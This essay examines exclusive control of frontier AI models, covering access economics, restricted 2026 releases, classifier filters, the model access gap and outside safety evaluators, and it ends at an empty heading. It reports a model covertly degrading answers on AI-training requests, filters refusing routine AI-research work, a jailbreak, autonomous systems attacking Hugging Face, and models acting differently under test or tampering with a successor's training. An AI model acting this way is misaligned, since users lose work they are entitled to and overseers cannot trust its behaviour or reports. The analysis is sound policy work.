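# Exclusive control of frontier AI: incentives, access and safety research

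## How exclusive control pays for AI development and what it withholds

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by running very large amounts of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until its answers become useful. Anyone who has the final weights can run the model and alter it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

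Exclusive control is the power to decide who may use, copy or study something. It can rest on law, contract, secrecy or ownership of scarce equipment, and control of a closed model usually rests on several of these at once. Developers rely on it because they pay for chips, electricity, data, salaries and failed training runs before they have any customers, and anyone with access to the resulting model files could copy them cheaply. A rival with a copy could avoid the cost of training and undercut the developer. Fewer developers will train models if they expect this to happen, but preventing it means that fewer people can use, build on or examine the models that exist. This conflict between rewarding developers and letting others use what they developed is the access-incentive tradeoff.

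### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Long before frontier AI, Nordhaus described information as "expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce" in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*. In an unregulated market, he argued, firms may avoid producing information or keep it secret, or the market may settle into imperfect competition. He judged all three outcomes inefficient. A closed model combines secrecy with imperfect competition.

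Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why no single price can both reward the producer of information and make it available to everyone who could benefit. Once information exists, everyone who could benefit should have it for the cost of passing it on, since one person's use leaves no less for the next. At that price, the producer recovers none of the cost of creating it. A higher price rewards the producer but excludes people who would have cost almost nothing to serve. Arrow expected private firms to underfund research even with property rights, because research is risky and much of its benefit goes to people who never paid for it.

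He also thought information was hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Any buyer can also pass it on. Without legal protection, the owner could keep an effective monopoly only by using the information alone, and Arrow doubted that this would be worth much, since other people might make better use of it. A hosted model avoids much of this problem. Customers send in text and receive text back, so they can try the model before paying and apply it to problems the developer never thought of, without receiving the weights. The protection is incomplete because, as Arrow also noted, using information reveals some of it, and a rival can train its own model on the answers.

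### How much exclusivity is enough?

Suppose one company has a model, and the number of people who would subscribe, in millions, is 100 minus the price in dollars. At $40, for example, 60 million people would subscribe. Serving each user costs $10, and training the model cost $1.5 billion. All figures are totals over the model's commercial life.

A company free to set any price *P* maximises (*P* − 10) × (100 − *P*) by charging $55. It then has 45 million users and earns $45 on each, or $2,025 million before the training bill. Another 45 million people would pay more than the $10 it costs to serve them but less than $55, so they go without. Their loss, net of the serving cost, ranges from $45 for those willing to pay the most down to nothing. It averages $22.50 per person, for a total of about $1,012 million.

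To find the lowest price that pays for training, set the same expression equal to 1,500. The answer is about $32.

| Price | Users | Earned above serving cost | Left after training | Loss from forgone use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 90 million | $0 | −$1,500 million | $0 |
| $32 | 68 million | $1,500 million | about $0 | $244 million |
| $55 | 45 million | $2,025 million | $525 million | $1,012 million |

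If a rule forced the price down to $10, 90 million people would want access to the model, but nobody would train it. Both users and the company are better off with the $55 monopoly. But compared with a price that just covers training, the monopoly brings in $525 million more, and the public loses nearly $770 million more in forgone use. The question is therefore both whether a developer needs exclusivity and how much it needs.

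Nordhaus's answer, published in 1969, was to limit how long protection lasts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) explain in *Intellectual Property* that a government would make protection permanent if it cared only about encouraging invention and grant none if it cared only about use, so a finite term balances the two. They also describe Gilbert and Shapiro's 1990 proposal to let protection run indefinitely but hold the price to whatever just covers the research. The example favors the second approach. A full monopoly for about three quarters of the model's life, followed by a price of $10, would also recover $1,500 million, but at a loss of $750 million instead of $244 million. Because the loss rises with the square of the markup, a small markup over a long period causes a smaller loss than a large markup over a short one.

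I would be wrong to read $32 as a recommendation for real models, though.

To set that price, someone outside the company must know both the training cost and the demand. The price also doesn't account for risk. If a training run has only a three-in-four chance of producing a saleable model, the successful models must earn $2,000 million on average, which requires a price of $50 and raises the loss to $800 million. A regulator who counted only the training cost of the successful model would set the price too low.

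In a 1992 model by Nancy Gallini, long patent protection gives rivals a reason to spend money inventing around the patent, so short, broad protection is better. Maurer and Scotchmer replied in 1998 that an owner can avoid this wasteful spending by licensing would-be imitators. The waste could be large in AI. If a rival spends another $1,500 million to train an equivalent AI model, competition can recover at most $1,012 million worth of forgone use, so the second model is worth its cost only if it is better or different.

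Developers may also need less formal protection than the example implies. In *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, Scherer (2015) lists what protects a firm that is first to market: the time rivals need to catch up, secrecy, reputation, lower costs from experience, and markets with room for only a few sellers. He cites a survey of 25 British companies in which compulsory licensing of all their patents, at reasonable royalties, would have cut research spending by 8 percent on average. In another survey, of 100 American companies, about 14 percent of inventions would not have been developed without patents. Bessen and Maskin note that software, computers and semiconductors were among the most innovative industries of the preceding forty years despite weak patents and rapid imitation. This is decent evidence that patents matter less than the simple theory implies, but much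 weaker evidence about closed models, because the surveyed firms could still rely on secrecy, which an AI developer would give up by releasing its weights.

The other way to pay for development is with public money. If a government funded the training and the price fell to $10, no use would be forgone, although the taxes would do some harm. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that public payment is better than exclusive rights when the sponsor can observe a project's cost and value. Exclusive rights make more sense when only firms know these, because a firm that backs a bad project loses its own money.

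### Follow-on innovation

The example treats a model as a finished product, but people also use models to make other things. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, criticised economists for studying inventions in isolation when almost all technical progress builds on earlier work. Follow-on innovation is research that builds on an earlier invention, or the products that come from that research.

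Some inventions, such as research tools, are valuable mainly for the later products they make possible. An inventor who earns nothing from those products has little reason to build the tool, but an owner with a strong claim on them can also prevent their development. Gallini (2002), in *The Economics of Patents*, notes that stronger patents may discourage valuable research that risks infringing an earlier patent. Gallini and Scotchmer give the example of James Watt, who refused to license his steam engine patents to people who wanted to improve on his design. After the patents expired in 1800, many inventions that had been held back appeared.

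Licensing is the standard remedy. If an improvement would add to the combined profit of the owner and the improver, they have a reason to agree on a license before the improver invests. The strength of the owner's rights then affects only how they split the profit. Such deals fail when the parties cannot agree on what the improvement is worth, or when a researcher needs permission from many owners.

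The argument also depends on the later work adding to joint profit, and a lot of research on AI models does not. A study showing that a model deceives its users may be very valuable to the public but cost the developer sales. The developer and the researcher would then have no surplus to divide, so even perfect bargaining would not produce a licence. Arrow's analysis suggests a similar problem for basic research, whose value is so uncertain that buyers are likely to underestimate it.

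An owner can also have a weak incentive to improve. Suppose someone finds a way to cut the serving cost in the example from $10 to $5. In a competitive industry with 90 million users, the inventor could collect $450 million by charging a royalty of $5 per user. The monopolist would gain only about $231 million from the same saving, because it serves fewer people and already earns a large profit. Arrow made this argument for a monopolist whose market nobody else can enter. Frontier developers do face rivals, and fear of losing customers to them may be a stronger motive to improve.

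### Patents, secrets and chips

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time, generally 20 years from filing, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Rivals can study the publication immediately and use the invention freely once the patent expires. Gallini treats disclosure as a benefit that could justify patents even if they did nothing to stimulate invention.

Developers of closed models mostly rely on trade secrets, contracts and ownership of chips for control, whatever legal rights may exist in the weights themselves. A trade secret has no expiry date and requires no publication, but protection ends if the secret gets out, and rivals are free to discover the same thing independently. Contracts bind only the people who accept them, but a developer can renew its terms of service indefinitely, and those terms can forbid uses that no patent would cover. Owning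 chips also gives a developer control, because a researcher without enough of them cannot train a frontier model even if they know exactly how.

Nobody has weighed incentives against access and decided how long exclusive control of a frontier model should last, as Nordhaus imagined a government doing for patents. A model's commercial advantage may be short, because competitors release models that are as good. This helps customers but does much less for researchers, since the developer can retire the old model without ever releasing its weights, its data or the records of how it was trained.

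Arrow's case for free distribution also fits weights and datasets better than it fits computing power. Many groups can use the same weights or dataset without using them up, and releasing weights requires only the owner's permission. An hour on a chip that goes to one group is unavailable to everyone else, so widening access to computing power means buying more of it or taking it from another user.

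### Levels of access

Many arrangements fall between a secret model and a public download, and researchers usually describe them with "box" terms. The table follows the classification in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), with employee-like access added.

| Level | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning |
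| Grey-box | See some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word; fine-tune the model (train it further) on chosen data |
| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internal activations; fine-tune it with a custom training objective |
| Employee-like | Consult internal systems, documents and staff |

Each level of access permits different research. With black-box access, a researcher who wants to know how often a model gives a rare, dangerous answer has to ask many times and count. With output probabilities, they can estimate the frequency much more directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, and examining activations can reveal behaviour that did not appear in any test conversation.

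The terms for levels of access are not standardised. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an accident, a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs and instructions but cannot see inside the model. Charnock and colleagues also classify access to early training checkpoints and versions without safety training as black-box if the evaluator can only query them. "Deep access" is a useful broader term for any access beyond ordinary inputs and outputs, including access to those checkpoints and versions.

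Besides access to a model, outsiders also need information and time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate dimensions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Employee-like access lets outside evaluators investigate questions that testing cannot answer, such as whether staff follow the company's safety rules. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines this access as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators such access to training, evaluation and deployment.

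### Profit, theft and misuse

Developers keep a model closed mainly to earn money from it, to stop criminals and foreign governments from stealing it, and to stop users from doing harm with it. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers can serve all three aims, because it prevents rivals from selling the same model, leaves fewer copies to steal, and makes it harder for users to remove the safeguards.

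Smaller restrictions also serve both security and commercial interests. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, information that is commercially valuable and could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Details of the filters that block dangerous requests would help an attacker get past them. A company that withholds either can truthfully cite security, even if its main concern is competition.

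One way to separate a company's reasons for refusing access is to ask what else would address each one. A licence that bars competing services would protect much of the profit. The company can guard against theft by having researchers work on its premises or run experiments through an interface that never releases the weights, and against misuse by vetting them. If it still refuses a researcher who accepts all these conditions, concerns about theft and misuse explain less of the refusal, and commercial secrecy, staff time or fear of embarrassment probably explain more.

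In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue for similar scepticism about automated decision systems generally. They write that trade secrecy can protect innovation but can also hide choices that benefit the company and harm the public. They want disclosure rules to distinguish between audiences, since a competitor may use information to free-ride while the public uses it for oversight.

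Safeguards have limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates much deeper outside scrutiny but accepts that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks with methods from other industries. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That inference seems weak, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow assessments.

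A developer can turn away many paying customers and lose little profit, so doing this is weaker evidence that it wants to prevent misuse than it appears. Suppose the company in the example cuts its users from 45 million to 30 million on safety grounds and admits those willing to pay most. It can now charge $70, and its earnings above serving cost fall by only $225 million, to $1,800 million. The loss from forgone use, which falls on the people it excludes, rises by almost $790 million. The company's earnings still cover the cost of training unless it admits fewer than about 22 million users.

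## Claude Mythos and other frontier models released only to selected users

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced a frontier model that only selected organisations could use at first. They restricted access mainly because the models were good at finding flaws in software, which helps hackers as well as the people who repair software. In April Anthropic chose its own users, but by late June the US government was approving them.

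### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. Through the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. It said it wanted to release models of this class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

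On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), neither Anthropic nor any other developer it knew of had yet built safeguards good enough for general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called robust enough. It attributed this to months of improvement, which makes the previous week's statement hard to understand. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

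Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) traced the order to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind the complaint and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models.

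Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI had named none of them. This was the tightest release of the year, although OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold. On the same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as a set of US organisations. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable for longer.

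Google's restrictions did not last as long. On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders while taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Paying subscribers were to get access next. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

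By the autumn, Anthropic had started taking applications for access instead of inviting users. In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals, and on 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2.

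### What defenders gained

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at developing exploits (working attacks that use a security flaw). It was unclear how much the model helped find flaws in practice, because the jump in reported vulnerabilities coincided with a surge in spending on the search for them.

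If the partners had used the whole $100 million in credit, they would have spent at most about $10,000 per serious flaw. That may be good value, depending on what an older model would have found in the same code for the same money, but the evidence Epoch AI collected doesn't settle that.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, but only a continuation of earlier progress on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

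The best-established gain is therefore in exploiting flaws, the skill attackers need most. Defenders also use exploits, for instance to check whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first, but they mostly need to find and repair flaws. Anthropic said that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models find. This evidence supports Anthropic's caution about general release more strongly than it supports the idea that Glasswing made the world's software much safer.

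Some people also questioned the caution. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that people in cybersecurity had reacted more calmly than governments. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reported that the Five Eyes security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer thought it possible to confine such abilities to benign users.

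If they are right, restricted release can only gain time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and Epoch AI's seven-month figure suggests a similar head start for exploits. The head start for finding flaws may have been close to zero.

### Who qualified

Anthropic chose organisations by how much harm an attack on their code would do. For most of its partners as of June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, but good security alone was not enough to qualify. Google used similar grounds for its Fairwind Program, which lets governments and trusted partners use its cyber defence tools. Flynn (2026) introduced the program on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments,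 healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders it prioritises.

This explains why AI safety researchers were mostly absent. A group that studies whether models deceive their users maintains no code that hospitals or banks depend on, so it could not have qualified, however secure its computers were. Anthropic named safety testers only as a priority for a later expansion. A few testers got early access in order to test the models. The AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview, and governments and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. But a safety group that wanted to use Mythos to write code and plan experiments had no obvious way to request access.

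The criteria for access also kept changing. In April an organisation needed to have important code, on 12 June its staff needed to be American, and two weeks later OpenAI's customers needed the administration's approval. A safety group that spent the spring improving its security in the hope of qualifying would have been working towards the wrong criterion.

In June, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Within weeks the government had taken over part of that decision. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists of both Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. An executive order signed in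 June had set up a voluntary framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release, but the government began approving customers before it had finished designing the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, summed up her objection as "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

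### How Fable diverts requests

Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request before it reaches Fable 5. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

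Anthropic set the classifiers to send most questions about biology or chemistry to Opus at launch, including ordinary ones, because it thought a narrow filter for bioweapons was no longer enough. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy and possibly for designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic planned to give a few biology researchers a version without the broader filter.

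The filters held up fairly well. In a public contest of more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of requests), although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all customer traffic on these models for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

Fable handled requests about building frontier language models differently, giving deliberately worse answers without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests, and listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a fixed direction, or fine-tuning a small number of weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude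 Fable 5*).

That percentage is a poor measure of the effect on the people affected. If people who train models send one of every thousand requests, 0.03 percent of all traffic is equal to 30 percent of theirs.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

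### Blocked work on AI training

Outside researchers had mixed experiences with Fable. One found it unusable for anything involving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, even on toy models. Fable refused a routine request to merge recent changes to a project and consider a new design for a language model. It refused again after the researcher removed the part about the design, so something earlier in the conversation may have been the cause. The researcher stopped using Fable for this work, partly because they worried that the answers it did give had been weakened.

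Another researcher used about two million tokens (word fragments, the unit by which companies charge for usage) working on an unusual design of their own and on small older models such as GPT-2, and met no obstacles. This person was careful to phrase requests neutrally and start new conversations. A third tried to trigger the AI-training filter and failed. The only refusal came when Fable's output mentioned spiking neural networks, which imitate the firing of nerve cells, so the biology filter was probably responsible.

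Other safety researchers had trouble with filters not aimed at AI training. People working on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it has harmful goals) lost time to the cybersecurity filters, including those on Opus 4.8. Someone doing conceptual work on AI strategy ran into blocks fairly often, some apparently from the biology filter.

These few volunteered reports can't show how common the problem was. They do suggest that the filters were erratic, and that the overlap between safety research and hacking or biology caused more trouble than the argument over AI training implied. The original hidden limits would have made even this impossible to learn, because they could have affected researchers without their noticing.

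### Safety or competition?

Anthropic explained in the system card that it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It had said the same in a February risk report, before it released any Mythos model. It also noted that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

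Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure looked far more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the view that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

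Either motive would lead a company to stop others from building large models with its help, so the blocks alone aren't enough to identify the motive, but their details are more informative.

Hiding the limits is hard to justify on safety grounds. Users who get no notice can't learn by trial and error how to evade a filter, but that advantage would be greater against hackers, and Anthropic showed them a notice. The refusals on toy models look like errors rather than evidence of a safety or commercial motive, since a toy model threatens neither the public nor Anthropic's sales.

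Howard's objection is weaker than it sounds. If the worry is about developers with poor safeguards, a company that trusts its own safeguards can exempt itself without contradiction, though this reasoning is also convenient for Anthropic. The block also has little effect on OpenAI or Google, which already have strong models. It mainly affects universities, small companies and developers of open models. They may well have weaker safeguards, but few of them could train a frontier model even with Fable's full help, because they lack the chips.

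The best evidence for a commercial motive is that Anthropic appears to have no programme for exempting people who study how models are trained, though many of them would pass any reasonable check and have no product to sell. It does vet security professionals and biologists and then lift the relevant filter for them. However, Anthropic may just not have got round to creating a similar programme for people who study training, since they bring in very little money.

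Anthropic therefore loses almost no business by refusing them. It does lose business by diverting most biology requests and by keeping customers' data for 30 days, so those measures are much better evidence that it takes misuse seriously. The limits on AI development probably serve competition at least as much as safety, but the filters for hacking and biology probably don't.

### The model access gap

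By July some safety researchers outside the companies were worried about a wider problem. They used the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well. AI is doing a growing share of research, and much useful safety work happens outside the companies. If outsiders have to work with weaker models, they will fall behind the developers whose systems they study. These researchers thought the gap would not close by itself and listed five possible causes, roughly from most to least serious.

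In late June the strongest models were not for sale. The argument then was that Mythos-class models would reach the public within weeks but might be the last generation to do so. They did reach the public, and so far they have not been the last, since Argon and Fable 5.2 followed. However, the worry that companies will withhold their strongest models has grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies wanted to stop releasing frontier models publicly. An unreleased version of Claude had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

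Companies don't publish how long they use a model internally before releasing it, so the delay has to be estimated. Interconnects put it at more than two months for Fable 5, counting from the end of training, but called the basis for its estimate imperfect. Fable was released nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, and some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this class for perhaps three months before the public did. The delay was shorter for Argon. Google employees had used it for some weeks before the September announcement, and general access came 13 days after the announcement.

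Two or three months matters little while successive models are similar, and a lot if AI starts to speed up its own development. Proponents illustrated this with the AI Futures model, a forecast of how many times faster AI will make software research:

| Forecast date | Developer's staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
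| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a three-month lag, insiders work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in the first row and 20 times as fast in the last. The later figures are speculative, and proponents conceded that they overstate the gap for safety groups, because much of those groups' work is not software research. But the conclusion depends only on progress speeding up while the lag stays the same.

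Employees probably use models without the filters that apply to public users. Proponents did not expect this difference to matter much, though they said it might within a year. Judging by Fable, they underestimated it. A filter on AI research is a particular problem for evaluators who measure how well a model can do that research, because it distorts their results.

Outsiders pay market prices and face limits on how much they can use. Prices fell during 2026, although proponents had expected them to rise as models needed more chips. A billion output tokens cost $125,000 with Mythos Preview and $50,000 with Fable 5. They cost $10,000 with Argon, at the prices given in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Well-funded groups could probably afford to keep up. Capacity may be a tighter limit than price. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could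 serve, so it planned from the start to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks.

**Elicitation** means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by fine-tuning it or building software around it. Employees can tune a model for their own tasks. Proponents thought most of the benefit would carry over to outsiders' work. That seems reasonable for groups that just want a capable assistant, but less so for groups that study the models themselves, because they may need deep access to do their research at all.

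The concern that wider release would spread dangerous abilities is a good argument against selling Mythos to everyone, and some people who worry about AI risk are glad to see public access shrink. But it is a poor reason to deny access to a few dozen safety researchers, when about 200 outside organisations already had Mythos before the June suspension. If a company admitted one vetted outsider for every five employees with access, the added risk would be small. Keeping models internal also carries a risk. In April, a safety researcher at OpenAI urged Anthropic to release Mythos with heavy filters, arguing that a developer learns much more about a model once the public uses it.

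The other reply is that the gap can't grow very large, because companies need the revenue from selling their best models. But companies have some room to avoid selling them. They could keep improving and selling versions of an older model, show the newest one privately to investors, or, as Mills reported in November, build it into products for business, science and mathematics without offering the model itself. Customers would still get much of the benefit and the company would still get paid, but safety researchers would have access only to the finished product, not the general model.

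## Outside safety evaluators working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would study the safety of its models from inside the company. Three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, investigate what AI systems can do and how they misbehave. The fourth, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside a model. People worried about the model access gap mostly wanted a strong model to help with their research. These evaluators also need to see unreleased models, training records and the company's own safety work, and OpenAI decides how much of that to show them.

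### What safety research requires

Before the current arguments began, Bucknall and Trager reviewed the literature and interviewed researchers to find out which forms of access different projects required (*Structured Access for Third Party Research*, 2023). They covered four areas of research, including evaluations (measuring what a model does), interpretability (working out how it does it) and robustness (checking whether it still behaves well under unusual or hostile inputs). For each area they identified the forms of access that at least some valuable and practical projects needed, such as the ability to modify a model's weights. At the time, developers offered most frontier models, including GPT-4, only through gated services.

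Some studies require more than the model itself. For instance, researchers may need the training data and earlier versions of the model to find out which part of a chatbot's training caused it to give bad medical advice.

Evaluators have since argued that black-box tests are too weak for the risks that worry them most. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made the general case that such tests can show that a model behaves in a certain way, but looking inside it can help explain why, which gives more confidence in a claim that it is safe. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepted that black-box tests had been useful as a first check, and focused on deception and other hidden behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.

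Access to a model's internals still doesn't help if evaluators get the model too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such tests miss. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with harmful goals could do damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a worrying incident. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

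Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Details became public in the summer of 2026. Apollo argues that the problem arose so early in development that testing the final model could not have caught it. That is a good argument for earlier access, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and did not prevent it.

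Evaluators received some non-public material before the November agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies had shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. In such arrangements, an evaluator mostly has to trust the company's account of its own procedures.

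### Two pledges and three dismissals

Anthropic was the first to pledge to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 12 September, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Ten days later OpenAI published a more detailed and more cautious document. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that it named four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. The first area was the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence was good enough, whether staff had kept to the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. The second area was the safeguards on its models, for which OpenAI wanted assessors to have grey-box access. Developers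 would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions.

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

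OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company cited "a thorough investigation" and violations of clear policies. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

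In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.

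Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share information that company rules forbid sharing, especially if the rules were written before the job existed. Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR, so the researchers' own accounts don't suggest a single motive. OpenAI could resolve much of this by saying which rules each person broke, though employers rarely do that and may have legal reasons not to.

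The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations it chose in November. The warning about access seems more accurate, although OpenAI might have imposed the same limits even without the dismissals.

Whatever the true reasons, the dismissals probably made evaluation harder. Evaluators learn a lot from employees who tell them where to look, and employees will say less if they think they could be fired for it. Forlini reports that, according to the letter, OpenAI's communications about the firings were making current staff afraid to speak up.

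### The November agreements

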